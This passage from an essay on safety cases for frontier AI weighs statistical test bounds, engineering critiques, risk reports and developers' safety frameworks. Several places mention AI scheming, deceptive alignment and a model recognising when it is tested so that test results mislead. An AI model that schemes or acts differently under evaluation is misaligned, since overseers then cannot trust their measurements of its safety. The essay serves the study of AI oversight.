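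If an executive still accepts 95% confidence in an argument that the chance of serious cyber harm is at most 1%, the doubt formula of Bishop and colleagues gives a worst-case chance of about 6%. Most of that comes from the 5% doubt about the argument. Barrett and colleagues themselves find it difficult to quantify confidence credibly, and think the main benefit of trying may be a better safety case.

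### The safety engineers' objections

Researchers justify safety cases for frontier AI by pointing to their use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues make the more basic objection that this record doesn't support frontier safety cases if they leave out the methods those industries rely on.

They consider the period before deployment the most important omission. *Safety Cases* focuses on the decision to deploy, so the argument becomes that a model is safe because its developer tested the finished product and found nothing wrong. Engineers instead argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its development, with tests such as firing birds at an engine being one step among many. The objection applies directly to statistical bounds on harmful answers, which are evidence about the finished model but usually reveal nothing about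 why it behaves well.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise the cyber template for supporting its claim of "no risk" from novel attacks with evidence but no argument linking the two. They also question how these documents define hazards. *Safety Cases* counts harm as catastrophic if it involves billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether giving a model the wrong goal becomes a hazard only once it could do that much damage. Including less severe harm would also make statistical testing easier, because smaller failures are more common and testers are more likely to be able to measure them.

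Their own case study is an argument in Goal Structuring Notation whose top goal is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". The two hazardous events it covers are deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals, and a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, the argument covers measures during development, at deployment and afterwards, and cites published research as evidence, including work on filtering dangerous material out of training data.

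The case study covers far more of a model's lifecycle than the cyber template's two sub-claims do. But its top goal is as absolute as the claim of "no risk", whereas Kelly's definition requires only acceptable safety. Its evidence also comes from separate studies of different systems, so it shows how to structure a safety argument but doesn't make one for any particular model.

The paper also mentions that OpenAI and Apollo Research reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1% by training a model to reason about safety rules. Feakins and colleagues describe this as an implicit argument for risk reduction, and suggest that the developer might accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. However, both figures come from tests. Before treating 1% as the residual risk, the developer would need a sub-claim that the model schemes no more often in use, which could be false if the model recognises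 when it is being tested.

### How far other work answers them

Lee and colleagues argue that safety cases for frontier models have to rely more on observed behaviour than traditional safety cases, which start from a specification, because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. This is a reasonable defence of testing, but safety cases should still cover decisions that developers control, such as what data to train on. The criticism about timing applies less to the debate sketch, which already covers both training and use.

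In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* moved the safety case to an earlier stage, proposing that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term aim, and acknowledges that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult to match because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought the September proposals would be far better than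 current practice if OpenAI fully implemented them, but was unsure whether they would be enough.

Statistical bounds are harder to use in safety cases for training, because training continually changes the model and a bound applies only to the version tested. The developer would have to repeat the test at intervals, divide the permitted error among the repetitions, and argue separately that the model cannot become much more dangerous between them.

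### Risk reports instead of safety cases

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in 2025 that developers should publish risk reports instead of safety cases. A risk report describes how much risk a model poses and the evidence for that, without having to conclude that the model is safe enough. Feakins and colleagues summarise him as arguing that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. They say the problem he describes resembles a failure that engineers call "paper safety", in which people write the document to confirm a decision they have already made.

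Greenblatt's concern is a serious one for statistical evidence. If a model fails all twenty trials, the upper bound on its success rate is 14%. In a risk report, the developer can just publish that figure. In a safety case, the figure has to meet some limit, which gives the developer a reason to choose a convenient limit or scoring rule after seeing the result. But a report with no limit leaves readers to decide whether 14% is tolerable, and they may know much less than the developer about what the model could do. Publishing the limit before the test would remove much of the temptation in a safety case, and a developer can publish both documents. The 14% depends on the same assumptions in both.

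### What developers' frameworks leave unstated

A safety case for a frontier model would normally take its limits from the developer's safety framework, the company's policy for handling catastrophic risks. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues rated 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

One criterion was whether the framework states the assumptions behind its "assurance processes", which are measures that provide positive evidence of safety, such as a safety case. Ten of the 12 developers scored 10% or less on it. Google DeepMind scored highest, with 50%, because its framework acknowledges that such processes need assumptions, for example about how a model is inclined to behave. The framework does not state the assumptions for any specific process. Meta's framework only implies one assumption, by noting that deception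 could make test results less reliable.

None of the developers stated a tolerable risk as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI's framework counts harm as severe if it kills or badly injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell what probability of such harm the company would accept. Anthropic's framework allowed the company to consider lowering its required safeguards if another developer had already built equally dangerous models without them, so even its qualitative standard could change.

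These scores measure whether a commitment appears in the document. Stelling and colleagues caution that scoring involves judgement and that companies' practice may differ. A developer with a low score may have stricter limits internally. But no framework set a measurable threshold for safeguards against misuse, such as a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards). A reader told that a model gives harmful answers at most 0.1% of the time, with 95% confidence, would have had no published limit to compare that with.
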